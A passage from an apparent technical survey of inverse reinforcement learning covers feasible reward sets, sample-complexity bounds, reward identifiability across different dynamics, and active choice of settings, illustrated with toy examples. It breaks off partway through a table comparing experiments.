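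On a synthetic problem and a transfer task, Herman and colleagues report that estimating rewards and dynamics jointly needed fewer samples and gave more accurate estimates of both. The advantage depends on the rewards and dynamics constraining each other. If the observer doesn't know the value of the other side, a safe bridge to an unpleasant place explains the 27% as well as a dangerous bridge to a pleasant one, until there are enough recorded crossings to tell them apart. Fokker–Planck inference avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the dynamics and the value are tied to one potential, so it needs less data if the assumption holds but gets both wrong if it doesn't.

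Joint estimation also assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics. An agent that wrongly believes the bridge is dangerous will avoid it, and the observer's estimate will lie between the agent's belief and the record of crossings. If a faulty turnstile sends 27% of visitors to the bridge at random, the same calculation still gives a 50% chance of falling.

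## The case for estimating every reward that fits

A record of bridge crossings can fit either a safe bridge to an unpleasant place or a dangerous bridge to a pleasant one. A method that returns a single reward has to choose between them on grounds outside the data. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, give a simple case. A diner can have a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, which are worth 1, 0.99 and −1 to her, so she always takes the muffin. Ng and Russell's rule, which makes the gap between the chosen action and the next best as wide as the cap on rewards allows, would give both the cake and the soup −1, although nothing in her behaviour suggests that she dislikes cake.

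The alternative is to return every reward that fits and leave the choice to the user, who may have other information, such as the diner's answers to direct questions. The user can also see which conclusions hold for every reward in the set (the muffin is at least as good as the cake) and which hold only for some (the cake is better than the soup).

### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward function, with values between −1 and 1, under which the expert's policy is optimal. Rewards may change from one time step to the next. Apart from the limits on size, a reward belongs to the set exactly when one can write it as

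r(s, a) = V(s) − (average of V over next states) − G(s, a),

where V(s) refers to the current step and the average to the next. V can be any function that is zero after the last step. G is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for other actions. It measures how much the expert would lose by taking the action. How often a soft-optimal expert takes an action determines this loss, but for a strictly optimal expert the data say only that it is not negative.

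With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, a reward function has 400 values. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and step, V has 100 free numbers and G has 300, which also total 400. Knowing the policy and the dynamics perfectly therefore rules out large regions of reward functions without determining any single reward.

Metelli and colleagues measure the error of an estimated set R̂ by its Hausdorff distance from the true set R:

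max( max over r in R of the distance to R̂, max over r̂ in R̂ of the distance to R ).

The distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and step, and the distance from a reward to a set is the distance to the nearest reward in that set.

Suppose the diner chooses only between muffin and cake, and takes the cake one day in a hundred. If she is strictly optimal, she must value the two equally, so the true set contains only rewards that do the same. An observer who has not yet seen her take the cake will include the reward (1, −1), whose nearest neighbour in the true set is (0, 0), so the error is 1. It takes about 300 observations to see a 1% action at least once with 95% probability. Once the observer has seen her take the cake, the estimated set is correct and further observations add nothing. The drawback is that a single careless choice changes the estimate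 as much as a regular habit would.

Errors in the dynamics usually have a more gradual effect. Each action at step h has a weighted error, which is the sum of the absolute errors in its estimated next-state probabilities times H − h + 1, the number of steps left. If ρ is the largest weighted error and the observer knows which actions the expert takes, the Hausdorff distance is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). With ten steps and a total error of 0.01 everywhere, the bound is about 0.18.

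This guarantee can fail if the observer restricts which rewards are allowed. Suppose the expert's action leads to the first of two rooms with probability 0.51, the alternative does so with probability 0.50, and the observer estimates the first number as 0.49. If rewards depend only on the room, the true set contains the rewards that are at least as high in the first room as in the second, and the estimated set contains those that are at least as high in the second as in the first. The distance between the sets is 1, and it would still be 1 if the true probability were 0.5001 and the estimate 0.4999. If rewards can also depend on the action, a reward of 1 in the first room and −1 in the second fits the estimate once 0.02 is added for the expert's action. Metelli and colleagues give similar examples for rewards that stay constant over time and for rewards with a minimum gap between the best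 and next-best actions, where the estimated set can even be empty. Restricting the rewards can therefore make the whole set harder to estimate, even though it usually makes a single best reward easier to learn.

### Why the number of states counts twice

The main theorem concerns a learner that can query any state, action and time step and already knows the expert's policy. To get within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ, any algorithm needs, on the hardest problems, a number of queries of order

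H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε².

If the dynamics are the same at every step, H² replaces H³. A simple algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. It takes one sample from every combination of state, action and step, recalculates an error bound for each, and repeats until every error bound is below ε. Choosing queries more selectively therefore can't help much in the worst case.

The number of states appears once because the learner has to study every action in every state. It appears again because each action may lead to any of S states, and the set includes rewards that value those states in every possible pattern. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and the learner has tried it 1,000 times. If the learner chose a pattern in advance, with half the states worth 1 and half worth −1, its estimate of the action's average value would have a standard error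 of about 0.03. But the absolute errors in the 100 estimated probabilities add up to about 0.25, and the estimate is off by that full amount if every state whose probability is too high is worth 1 and every other state is worth −1. Reducing this worst-case error to 0.03 takes about 64 times as many trials.

The proof of the lower bound uses the same idea. It makes half of an action's next states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. The number of clearly different ways to do this grows exponentially with S, so finding the right one requires information proportional to S.

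With H = 10, A = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 5 × 10⁷ for 10 states and 4 × 10⁹ for 100. These figures ignore constants. With the constants from the proofs, the lower bound for 10 states is about 14,000 queries and the upper bound is about four billion, although the lower bound requires at least 12 steps and δ of at most 1/32, which this example just misses. The figures also describe the worst case, so a given task may need fewer queries. For instance, if the learner knew that each action could lead to only two particular states, the second factor of S would disappear.

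### Assuming a margin

Komanduru and Honorio's method needs fewer samples because it looks for only one reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. Under Ng and Russell's condition, each alternative action in each state gives a list of S coefficients, and a reward fits if the sum of its values, weighted by the coefficients, is at least zero for every list. Each list is a point in S-dimensional space. If the points surround the origin, no reward fits except zero everywhere. If the origin lies on the boundary of the region they span, some rewards fit, but only with ties, and the slightest error in the estimated dynamics can make those rewards fail, so no finite sample is enough. If the origin lies outside the region, some reward makes the expert's action strictly best in every state.

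Komanduru and Honorio assume that the origin lies outside, with a margin κ: some reward whose absolute values add up to 1 makes every alternative worse by at least κ. They also let w be the largest number of states to which any action can lead. Their method then succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

(64/(ακ²)) × (((w − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² × log(4SA/δ),

where α is a lower limit on the probability of reaching any given state in the first step.

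With four actions and δ = 0.05, going from 10 states to 100 raises the logarithm only from 8.1 to 10.4. But the probabilities of reaching the different states add up to at most 1, so α is at most 1/S under any one way of sampling. If α equals 1/S and κ and w stay the same, the whole bound rises about 13-fold, while the expression for the feasible set rises about 80-fold.

The margin may well shrink as states are added, and Komanduru and Honorio (2021) use this to obtain a lower bound of order S log S in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They construct a family of problems with two actions. The expert's action leads to every state with equal probability, and the other action has slightly different probabilities that vary from problem to problem. The right reward for one problem is wrong for all the others, so the observer has to work out which problem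 produced the data. By their formula, identifying the problem correctly more than half the time takes at least about 47 transitions with 100 states and about 800 with 1,000.

The margin in this family shrinks roughly as S^(−3/2). For a general margin, the lower bound is of order log S/(S²κ²), so it doesn't contradict the logarithmic upper bound. The two bounds are still far apart. For the family in the proof, where every action can lead to every state, the upper bound is of order S⁶ log S. In simulations with seven states and seven actions, five methods, including Bayesian and Gaussian process ones, found a valid reward less than half the time when the sample size was near the lower bound, and improved only when it was well above that bound.

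### Exploring from a fixed starting point

Few learners outside a simulator can start the system in any state they like. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi study a learner that must start each run in the same place and learns the expert's recommended action only in the states it reaches. Their algorithm, AceIRL, keeps an upper bound on the reward error for every state, action and step. Each bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits. AceIRL then works backwards from the last step to turn these into bounds on the error in long-run value.

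A greedy version of the algorithm treats the error bounds as rewards and explores where they are largest. The full version predicts how much each exploration policy would reduce the errors. It also ignores errors that matter only for policies unlikely to be optimal.

With rewards of at most 1, both versions need at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples, as does uniform sampling from freely chosen states under the same measure of success. This bound grows only linearly with S, which Metelli and colleagues attribute to an easier criterion that compares a reference pair of rewards instead of the worst reward in either set.

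In one test, the learner could follow four paths with different, unknown chances of making progress, and one of them led to a goal. Lindner and colleagues counted the samples needed to bring the loss below 40% of the difference between the best and worst policies. Random exploration took about 17,800 samples, the greedy version 24,200 and the full version 10,800, when the learner updated its exploration policy every 50 runs. Uniform sampling from freely chosen states took only 1,900. On small randomly generated problems, every strategy needed 21 to 27 samples, so the exploration strategy seems to matter mainly when some states are hard to reach. These tests measured the performance of a policy trained on one reward from the estimated set, not the accuracy of the whole set.

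### When the recordings are all there is

Many observers cannot explore at all. For them, *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) first relaxes the definition of the feasible set. The usual definition requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. The relaxed definition requires only that the policy achieve the highest possible total reward from the expert's usual starting states.

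Even this set may be impossible to learn, because it depends on where untried actions lead. Suppose an expert always walks past a closed door, and nobody in the recordings opens it. A reward for being in the library fits the expert's behavior if the door leads to a cupboard, but not if it leads to the library, and more recordings of the same kind won't show which it is.

Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate one set inside the true set and another around it. The inner set contains rewards that fit wherever the door leads, such as a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others. The outer set adds the rewards that fit for at least one possible destination, including the reward for being in a library. Their algorithm PIRLO allows for sampling error, so that with high probability its inner estimate contains only rewards that fit and its outer estimate contains all of them. PIRLO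 needs more samples than their simpler algorithm, IRLO, which lacks this guarantee.

A designer could use the two sets to check a proposed reward. It explains the expert's behavior if it is in the inner set and doesn't if it is outside the outer set. If it is in the outer set but not the inner one, the designer needs data on the untried actions. An expert who always takes the same action in each state never tries the alternatives, so that data has to come from someone else.

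### Scoring rewards by compatibility

Known features removed the linear methods' dependence on the number of states S, but estimating the feasible set still depends on it. Lazzati and colleagues prove this for linear Markov decision processes, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The number of expert samples needed is at least proportional to S, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask for its action in any state, because the features describe the rewards and the dynamics but the learner still has to look up the expert's action state by state. If the learner already knows the expert's policy everywhere, of order H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploratory runs are enough, whatever the number of states.

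Linear features can also leave the set almost empty. Suppose the expert sees one randomly chosen room per run and always acts on the preference for rooms that are large or bright but not both. With the same three features as before, only all-zero weights fit, so the set contains only the reward that is zero everywhere.

Lazzati and colleagues propose to score rewards instead of only accepting or rejecting them. The score of a reward r is

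C(r) = (the highest average total any policy earns under r) − (the expert's average total under r).

A reward's non-compatibility with the expert is the gap, under that reward, between the best possible behavior and the expert's. Rewards in the feasible set score zero. In the diner's case, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup scores 0.01, because the muffin she took is worth 0.01 less than the cake. A reward of −1 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup scores 2. The feasible set excludes both, although the first is nearly right. The user chooses a threshold and accepts every reward that scores below it.

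This is easier to estimate because a mistake about a state the expert rarely visits hardly changes either average. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without a reward, collecting enough data to plan well for any reward it is later given. Given a candidate reward, it estimates the best achievable total from the exploration data and the expert's total from the demonstrations. For linear rewards, it needs the demonstrations only to estimate the expert's average features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

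In a linear Markov decision process, CATY-IRL estimates every score to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from at most of order

H³d log(1/δ)/ε² expert trajectories and

H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploratory runs,

apart from logarithms. With ten features, ten steps, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that is about 120,000 expert trajectories and 52 million exploratory runs, ignoring constants, for totals that can range from −10 to 10. Neither number depends on S, so the guarantee also covers continuous states.

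With a finite number of states and no features, the number of exploratory runs needed is of order H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² if the user may later ask about any reward. If the user will test only a few rewards, known in advance, the S inside the brackets disappears. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in either case, except by logarithmic factors, so the second factor of S is unavoidable when the data must serve every reward.

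They acknowledge that linear dynamics are too strong an assumption for many real tasks, and they leave experiments to later work. We also can't learn more about the diner from the score than from her choices. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, though it reverses her preference between cake and soup.

### Imperfect demonstrators

A threshold above zero also allows for experts who make mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate threshold for each of several demonstrators. Someone has to declare an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The method keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, so that the limits have a fixed scale.

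Suppose a diner takes the muffin half the time and loses at most 0.05 on average. Under any reward that satisfies this limit, the muffin is at most 0.1 worse than the best dish, because with a larger gap the muffin days alone would push the average loss above 0.05. So if the limit is tight, a demonstrator who is often wrong can reveal nearly as much as one who is always right.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards that fit. Kim and colleagues prove that the set strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is below the share of time it spends on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 20 pairs and the new one spends 40% of its time on others, a limit below 0.02 is enough. They also give conditions under which the true best policy is nearly optimal for every remaining reward, even if no demonstrator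 comes close to that policy. On some problems, maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while the error of the set approaches zero.

These theorems assume that each demonstrator's average behaviour is known exactly, so they don't establish how many trajectories the method needs. They also assume that the declared limits are correct. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward, and a very loose one excludes almost nothing.

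### Using a set of rewards

A planner usually needs one reward, so anyone who wants to use the estimated set still has to choose a reward from it. The set by itself gives little basis for choosing. Kim and colleagues point out that their set still includes the degenerate reward that has the same value everywhere, and that a solver may return it unless the user adds further conditions.

One option, which they credit to Lazzati and Metelli, is to use the centre of the set. For the diner who always takes the muffin, if all rewards between −1 and 1 that fit her behaviour count equally, the centre is 0.5 for the muffin and −0.25 each for cake and soup. This treats cake and soup alike, which is more neutral than most selection rules, but it still assumes something about her tastes.

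The other option is to act robustly by choosing the policy with the best worst-case result over the set, as Syed and Schapire do for unknown weights. Suppose the muffins run out and somebody has to order for the diner. The set contains one reward of 1, 1 and −1 for muffin, cake and soup, and another of 1, −1 and 1. Ordering either remaining dish could leave her 2 worse off than the other would, and tossing a coin reduces the worst average loss to 1. Observing another hundred breakfasts with muffins available would not reduce that loss further, but observing one without them would show which dish she prefers.

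## Whether more data or different dynamics is needed

A small dataset may yield a poor reward for two reasons. It may contain too few runs, in which case more will help. Or every run may come from a setting in which very different rewards produce the same behaviour, in which case the observer needs runs from another setting. Running out of muffins, for example, changes what an observer can learn from the diner's choices without changing her tastes.

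The 1/n theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour applies to a single setting, and its error measure ignores reward changes that don't affect behaviour in that setting. Those changes can matter a great deal under different dynamics.

### Potential shaping

Give each state s any number c(s), and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ × (the average of c over next states).

On average, this adds c(s₀) − γc(s₁) at the first step, γc(s₁) − γ²c(s₂) at the second after discounting, and so on. Each subtraction cancels the next addition, so only c(s₀) remains. The agent cannot affect the state it starts in, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell described this change in 1999, and c is known as a shaping potential.

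A reward for 10 states and 5 actions consists of 50 numbers. The policy provides only 40 independent constraints on them, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves ten numbers undetermined, which are the values of the potential in each state. Cao and colleagues generated a random problem of this size and gave their program the exact policy. From six random starting points, the program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. Even unlimited trajectories would have revealed only the policy and the dynamics, which the program already had, so more data from that setting could not have identified the true reward.

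For a smaller example, suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a library and the right door to a cellar, and the run ends in whichever room the agent enters. Set β = 1 and leave out discounting. Compare two rewards:

- the library reward, which is 1 for being in the library and 0 otherwise;
- the door reward, which is 1 for taking the left door and 0 otherwise.

Shaping turns the library reward into the door reward if c is −1 in the library and 0 elsewhere. Under both rewards, the agent takes the left door 73% of the time. The record is therefore equally probable under both, whether it covers a hundred runs or a million.

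Now suppose someone swaps the rooms. The library reward predicts that the agent will take the left door 27% of the time, while the door reward still predicts 73%. If the library reward is right, each run in the swapped house multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.6 on average, so about seven runs bring them to 20 to 1.

The door reward fails after the swap because it rewards the action that used to lead to the library, rather than entering the library. A reward of 1 for walking into the library, by either door, would also survive the swap, so shaping itself is not the problem. The same failure occurs whenever an observer writes a shaped reward as a function of state and action, because the reward is then averaged over next states under the old dynamics.

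### Identifying a reward from two settings

Let b be the reward for the left door and w the reward for the library. The right door and the cellar have zero reward. The log-odds of going left are b + w in the original house and b − w in the swapped one. If these log-odds are 1 and −1, b must be 0 and w must be 1.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two soft-optimal agents have the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors. The observer can write the reward in terms of either agent's policy and values, and the two expressions must agree:

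β log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ × (average of V₁ over next states) = β log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ × (average of V₂ over next states).

There is one equation for each state and action, and the only unknowns are the 2S values. Adding a constant to the reward shifts all the values without affecting either policy, so one degree of freedom always remains. If it is the only one, the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

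Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities in the two settings, and then stack the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2S − 1. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the requirement in terms of shaping. No potential in one setting may change the reward in the same way as a potential in the other, unless the change only adds a constant.

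Many pairs of settings meet the condition. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and all had the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 cells, a pair of settings met the condition when the agent's moves went astray 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other.

Observing behavior under different discount factors can replace observing it under different dynamics. In the house, if the agent discounts the room's reward by γ, the log-odds are b + γw, so a patient agent and an impatient one again provide two equations. When Cao and colleagues gave their program a second policy, for a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95, it recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before. The agent's actions still have to lead to places that are varied enough, and the observer has to know both discount factors.

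A deadline can have the same effect within one setting. With one step left, the agent considers only the immediate reward and the known value of the final state. With more steps left, it also considers later rewards. If the reward function doesn't change over time, comparing the agent's behaviour at different times can separate the influence of immediate rewards from that of later ones. Cao and colleagues show, for example, that runs of d + 1 steps are enough if moves are deterministic, the agent can stay in its starting state and every other state is at most d moves away. The house doesn't meet these conditions because the agent is in the hall only at the first step.

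Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of settings is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant, if the state includes a variable that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather. But an observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to identify the reward. They also show that every reward that fits the experts' behaviour in two settings gives the best policy in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not rule out any more rewards. In a grid world with changing winds, watching four experts, each under a different wind pattern, was enough to predict behaviour under new patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous.

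### How different the settings must be

The rank condition either holds or fails, which can be misleading when data is finite. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two actions, γ = 0.9, a good state worth 1, and a bad state worth 0. In one setting, the agent lands in the bad state 75% of the time whatever it does. In the other, it lands there 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state raises the probability slightly, say to 26%.

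The rank condition holds, so knowing the policies exactly would identify the reward. But the reward with its sign reversed fits almost as well. Under the true reward, the agent would take the unusual action 49.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% under the reversed reward. It takes about 74,000 visits to the bad state for the data to favour the true reward by 20 to 1. Under new dynamics that let the agent choose whether to stay in the good state or leave, it would stay 66% of the time under the true reward and 36% under the reversed one.

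In the house example, data and differences in dynamics can substitute for each other. Suppose the doors aren't fully swapped in the second house, and the left one leads to the library 95% of the time and the right one 5% of the time. The log-odds are then b + 0.9w, which differs from the original b + w by only 0.1w. With 100 runs in each house, the standard error of w is about 3.2, compared with 0.16 for a full swap. Matching the full swap's precision would take about 400 times as many runs.

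Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between settings with principal angles. In the space of all rewards, the shaping changes for one setting form a flat surface with one dimension per state. The surfaces for two settings always share the direction that adds a constant, and the second principal angle, θ, is the smallest angle between the surfaces once that direction is set aside. If each expert loses at most ε under the learned reward in its own setting, the loss from using that reward under any other dynamics is at most

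ε/(C sin²(θ/2)),

where C depends on the problem. Halving a small angle therefore means that ε has to be four times smaller. The number of demonstrations in their guarantee grows as 1/ε², so it rises 16-fold. In the house, halving the difference between the log-odds only quadruples the number, so the guarantee is probably pessimistic. In their grid-world tests, with between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per expert, the learned reward transferred better as the winds that distinguished the two experts' settings grew stronger.

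They also bound the loss when all the demonstrations come from one setting. The bound is the larger of two terms. The first shrinks as the fit improves, while the second depends only on the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics, so more data cannot reduce it. If the dynamics hardly change, the second term is small and one setting may be enough.

If the observer estimates the dynamics from recordings, errors make this rank test unreliable too. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed a threshold proportional to the error in the estimated dynamics.

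### Restricting the reward class

Allowing fewer rewards can also remove the ambiguity. If a reward can depend only on the state, the door reward is no longer possible, and runs from the original house alone give w = 1. Cao and colleagues derive the exact condition for this to work in general. For example, if moves are deterministic, the actions must link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The condition fails for an agent that always alternates between home and office, since raising the reward at home by 1 and lowering it at the office by 1/γ has no effect on its behaviour.

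Features can have the same effect. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest based on its capital and a productivity level it can't influence. With 400 states, the rank was 552, short of the required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, two settings were enough to identify all three weights exactly.

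These results depend on the assumption being true. If the agent actually likes the left door, perhaps because it is easier to open, a state-only reward fits the original house perfectly but makes the wrong prediction after the swap. The restriction hides the ambiguity without resolving it, and a penalty on large weights can do the same. The penalty splits the credit evenly, with b = w = 0.5, and the resulting reward predicts that the agent will go left half the time in the swapped house.

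The data can only partly test such a restriction. With 10 states and 5 actions, a state-only reward has to satisfy 40 equations with nine useful unknowns, so it cannot reproduce most policies, and a poor fit shows that the restriction is wrong. But if the true reward differs from some state-only reward only by shaping, the fit is perfect and no amount of data from that setting can reveal the error.

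### Choosing the next setting

If the learner can change the setting, it makes sense to choose the changes carefully. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner who can observe behaviour in any setting it chooses needs only on the order of log(S/ε) settings to identify a reward for S states to within ε. In their more realistic version, the learner has a limited choice of settings and few demonstrations, and greedily picks the settings that rule out the most rewards.

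Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability distribution over rewards and request demonstrations in the setting where they expect their current estimate to perform worst. They measure this by the regret from following the estimate's policy, averaged over the distribution. Regret is close to zero when the agent's actions make no difference, so the method tends to avoid impossible tasks. It has no guarantee on the number of demonstrations.

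Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide one. Their learner has a fixed list of available dynamics and chooses one in each round, where it then observes one or more expert trajectories. They have in mind a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The method has four steps:

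1. During a warm-up, go through the available dynamics in turn, and estimate the reward weights by minimising the min-max loss summed over all rounds.
2. At the current estimate, calculate the information matrix for each of the available dynamics, and add up the matrices for the rounds so far.
3. For each of the available dynamics, find how much information it would add in each direction relative to the total already collected there. Choose the one with the largest relative gain.
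4. Observe the expert under those dynamics, update the estimate and return to step 2.

Each run in the original house adds about 0.39 to the information about changes that raise b and w together, and nothing to the information about changes that raise one and lower the other. Each run in the swapped house adds about 0.39 to the second total and nothing to the first. After 99 original runs and one swapped run, the totals are about 39 and 0.39. Another original run would increase the first total by 1%, while another swapped run would double the second, so the method selects the swapped house.

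Large relative gains also indicate where the learned reward is likely to fail, because behaviour there responds to directions in which the estimate is still poor. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the loss under any of the available dynamics is at most the relative gain times a measure of the remaining uncertainty. As the rounds accumulate, the gains shrink, and with high probability the loss under the worst of the available dynamics is of order

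d_eff × d/n,

apart from logarithms. Here n is the total number of expert trajectories, and d counts only the directions that at least one of the available dynamics reveals. The effective dimension d_eff is a worst case over the available dynamics, and equals βd if they are all deterministic. The warm-up may take up at most half of the rounds, and the number of trajectories per round may be at most d_eff × H²/β. If changing the setting is laborious, the observer can therefore collect many runs before each change.

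For the active method, the number of available dynamics affects only the warm-up. If a learner instead keeps going through all the available dynamics, the same analysis gives a bound with their number in place of d. With 100 available dynamics and ten directions, the active method's bound is a tenth as large.

The theorem assumes known features and dynamics, finitely many states and actions, and a soft-optimal expert with a known β. A wrong β or a suboptimal expert adds an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose β is 1 in the original house but 2 in the swapped one, where the agent is less careful. The log-odds are then 1 and −0.5, and an observer who assumes β = 1 in both houses will infer b = 0.25 and w = 0.75 instead of the true values, 0 and 1.

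For dynamics outside the list, the bound has a second term, which measures how strongly behaviour under those dynamics responds to directions that none of the available dynamics reveal. This term is a bias that only a better list can reduce, however many trajectories the observer collects.

The theorem also requires an extremely long warm-up. For the two houses, the formula gives about 550,000 runs for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, although a few dozen runs in each house would be enough to tell which reward is right. Villin and colleagues call this conservative, and in their experiments they used a third of the budget for the warm-up instead.

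### Up to five times fewer demonstrations

The fivefold saving comes from a test with 100 random mazes, each with 49 states and three goals of different value. The learner observed one expert trajectory per round, and the results are averages over 20 runs. Without a warm-up, the active method needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case loss that a learner going through the mazes in turn reached after 100. The two-phase method, which the theorem covers, caught up with the version without a warm-up after about 60 trajectories. The saving probably depends on having many redundant mazes, since a learner that takes them in turn uses all 100 trajectories to see each one once.

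Many of the mazes it chose were impossible to solve. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is worth more than another. The regret-based method of Buening and colleagues is unlikely to choose such a maze.

Villin and colleagues also compared methods on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and ten available dynamics. In one version, all ten dynamics were about equally different from one another, and in the other, some pairs differed more than others. The table shows each method's worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new dynamics after 100 expert trajectories.

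| Method | Evenly different dynamics | Unevenly different dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active, two-phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each of the dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned from one setting | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning from one setting | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Generative adversarial imitation | 26.62 | 96.06 |
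| Robust imitation across settings | 4.91 | 24.47 |

In the first column, using several settings matters far more than how the learner chooses them. In the second column, the active method without a warm-up reduces the loss by 36% compared with taking the dynamics in turn, and by 24% compared with environment design, an older method. Villin and Dimitrakakis worked on both the active method and environment design, so a poor implementation of environment design is unlikely to explain the 24% difference.

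A reward learned from one setting did worse on new dynamics than behavioural cloning, even though transfer is a main reason for learning a reward. When the ten dynamics were equivalent, all the methods performed about equally well, and choosing between settings brought no benefit. The experiments all used small problems where the learner knew the dynamics and could solve for the best policy exactly, so it is unknown how much data choosing settings would save on a real robot.

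### Telling the two problems apart

If rewards are linear and the dynamics are known, an observer can find the directions that a setting hides before collecting any data, by simulating an agent that acts at random. If behaviour in the new setting depends on a direction that all the recorded settings hide, more runs from those settings will not help.

Otherwise, the observer can hold back some expert runs from a second setting, fit the reward to increasing amounts of data from the first, and see whether the predictions improve in both settings. The table shows the expected result for the two houses when the agent cares only about the library and the method slightly penalises large weights. Each error is the average divergence per run between the agent's behaviour and the prediction.

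| Runs used for fitting | Error in original house | Error in swapped house |
|---|---|---|
| 100 original | 0.005 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 original | 0.0005 | 0.11 |
| 100 original and 100 swapped | 0.005 | 0.005 |

If the error in the second setting keeps falling as the observer adds runs from the first, the dataset was too small. If the error levels off, as it does here, the observer should fit both settings together. If that removes the error, the observer needed data from different dynamics. If an error remains in either setting no matter how many runs the observer adds, no reward function in the class fits both settings, and the class has to change.

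A researcher watching wild monkeys can't rearrange their habitat, but Rolland and colleagues point out that observing a single agent as its environment changes can provide the same information, as long as the agent adapts and its reward stays fixed. If a flood cuts off one feeding site for a few weeks, the monkeys' new routes may reveal more about what they value than another year of ordinary foraging.

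## How restricted and flexible rewards compare on the same small datasets

An observer who cannot collect more runs or change the setting can still choose the reward class, trading approximation error against estimation error. A fair comparison must fit restricted and flexible classes to the same demonstrations, and only a handful of experiments have done this.

### Where the error curves cross

A made-up example shows what to expect. Suppose a linear reward has 4 weights, and even the best weights leave a divergence of 0.05 from the agent's behaviour. A flexible reward can match the behaviour exactly but acts as if it had 100 free parameters. In large samples, each free parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the average divergence, so after n runs the errors are

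linear: 0.05 + 2/n,

flexible: 50/n.

The last column of the table is for a flexible reward with only 20 free parameters, because the observer has added a penalty that happens to suit the true reward. All the numbers are invented, and the formula is unreliable in the first rows.

| Runs | Linear, 4 weights | Flexible, 100 free parameters | Flexible, 20 free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.117 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
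| 100 | 0.070 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.057 | 0.17 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The linear reward is better up to 960 runs in the first comparison and up to 160 in the second. In general, the flexible reward becomes better once the number of runs exceeds the difference in free parameters divided by twice the linear reward's misfit. A better feature that halves the misfit therefore doubles this threshold. If the features are complete, the misfit is zero and the linear reward is better at every sample size.

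Researchers have looked for such crossings mainly in simulations. Four comparisons have the following designs.

| Comparison | Tasks | Features | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Koltun (2012) | Moving on a plane, controlling a two-joint arm | 25 bumps on a grid, or position only | Reward lost from 32 new starting points |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues (2015) | Objectworld, Binaryworld | Distances to colours, or the colours of nine cells | Reward lost relative to the best policy |
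| Jin and colleagues (2015) | Objectworld, Binaryworld, highway driving | As above, plus distances to vehicles and the car's speed | Reward lost, and probability of speeding |
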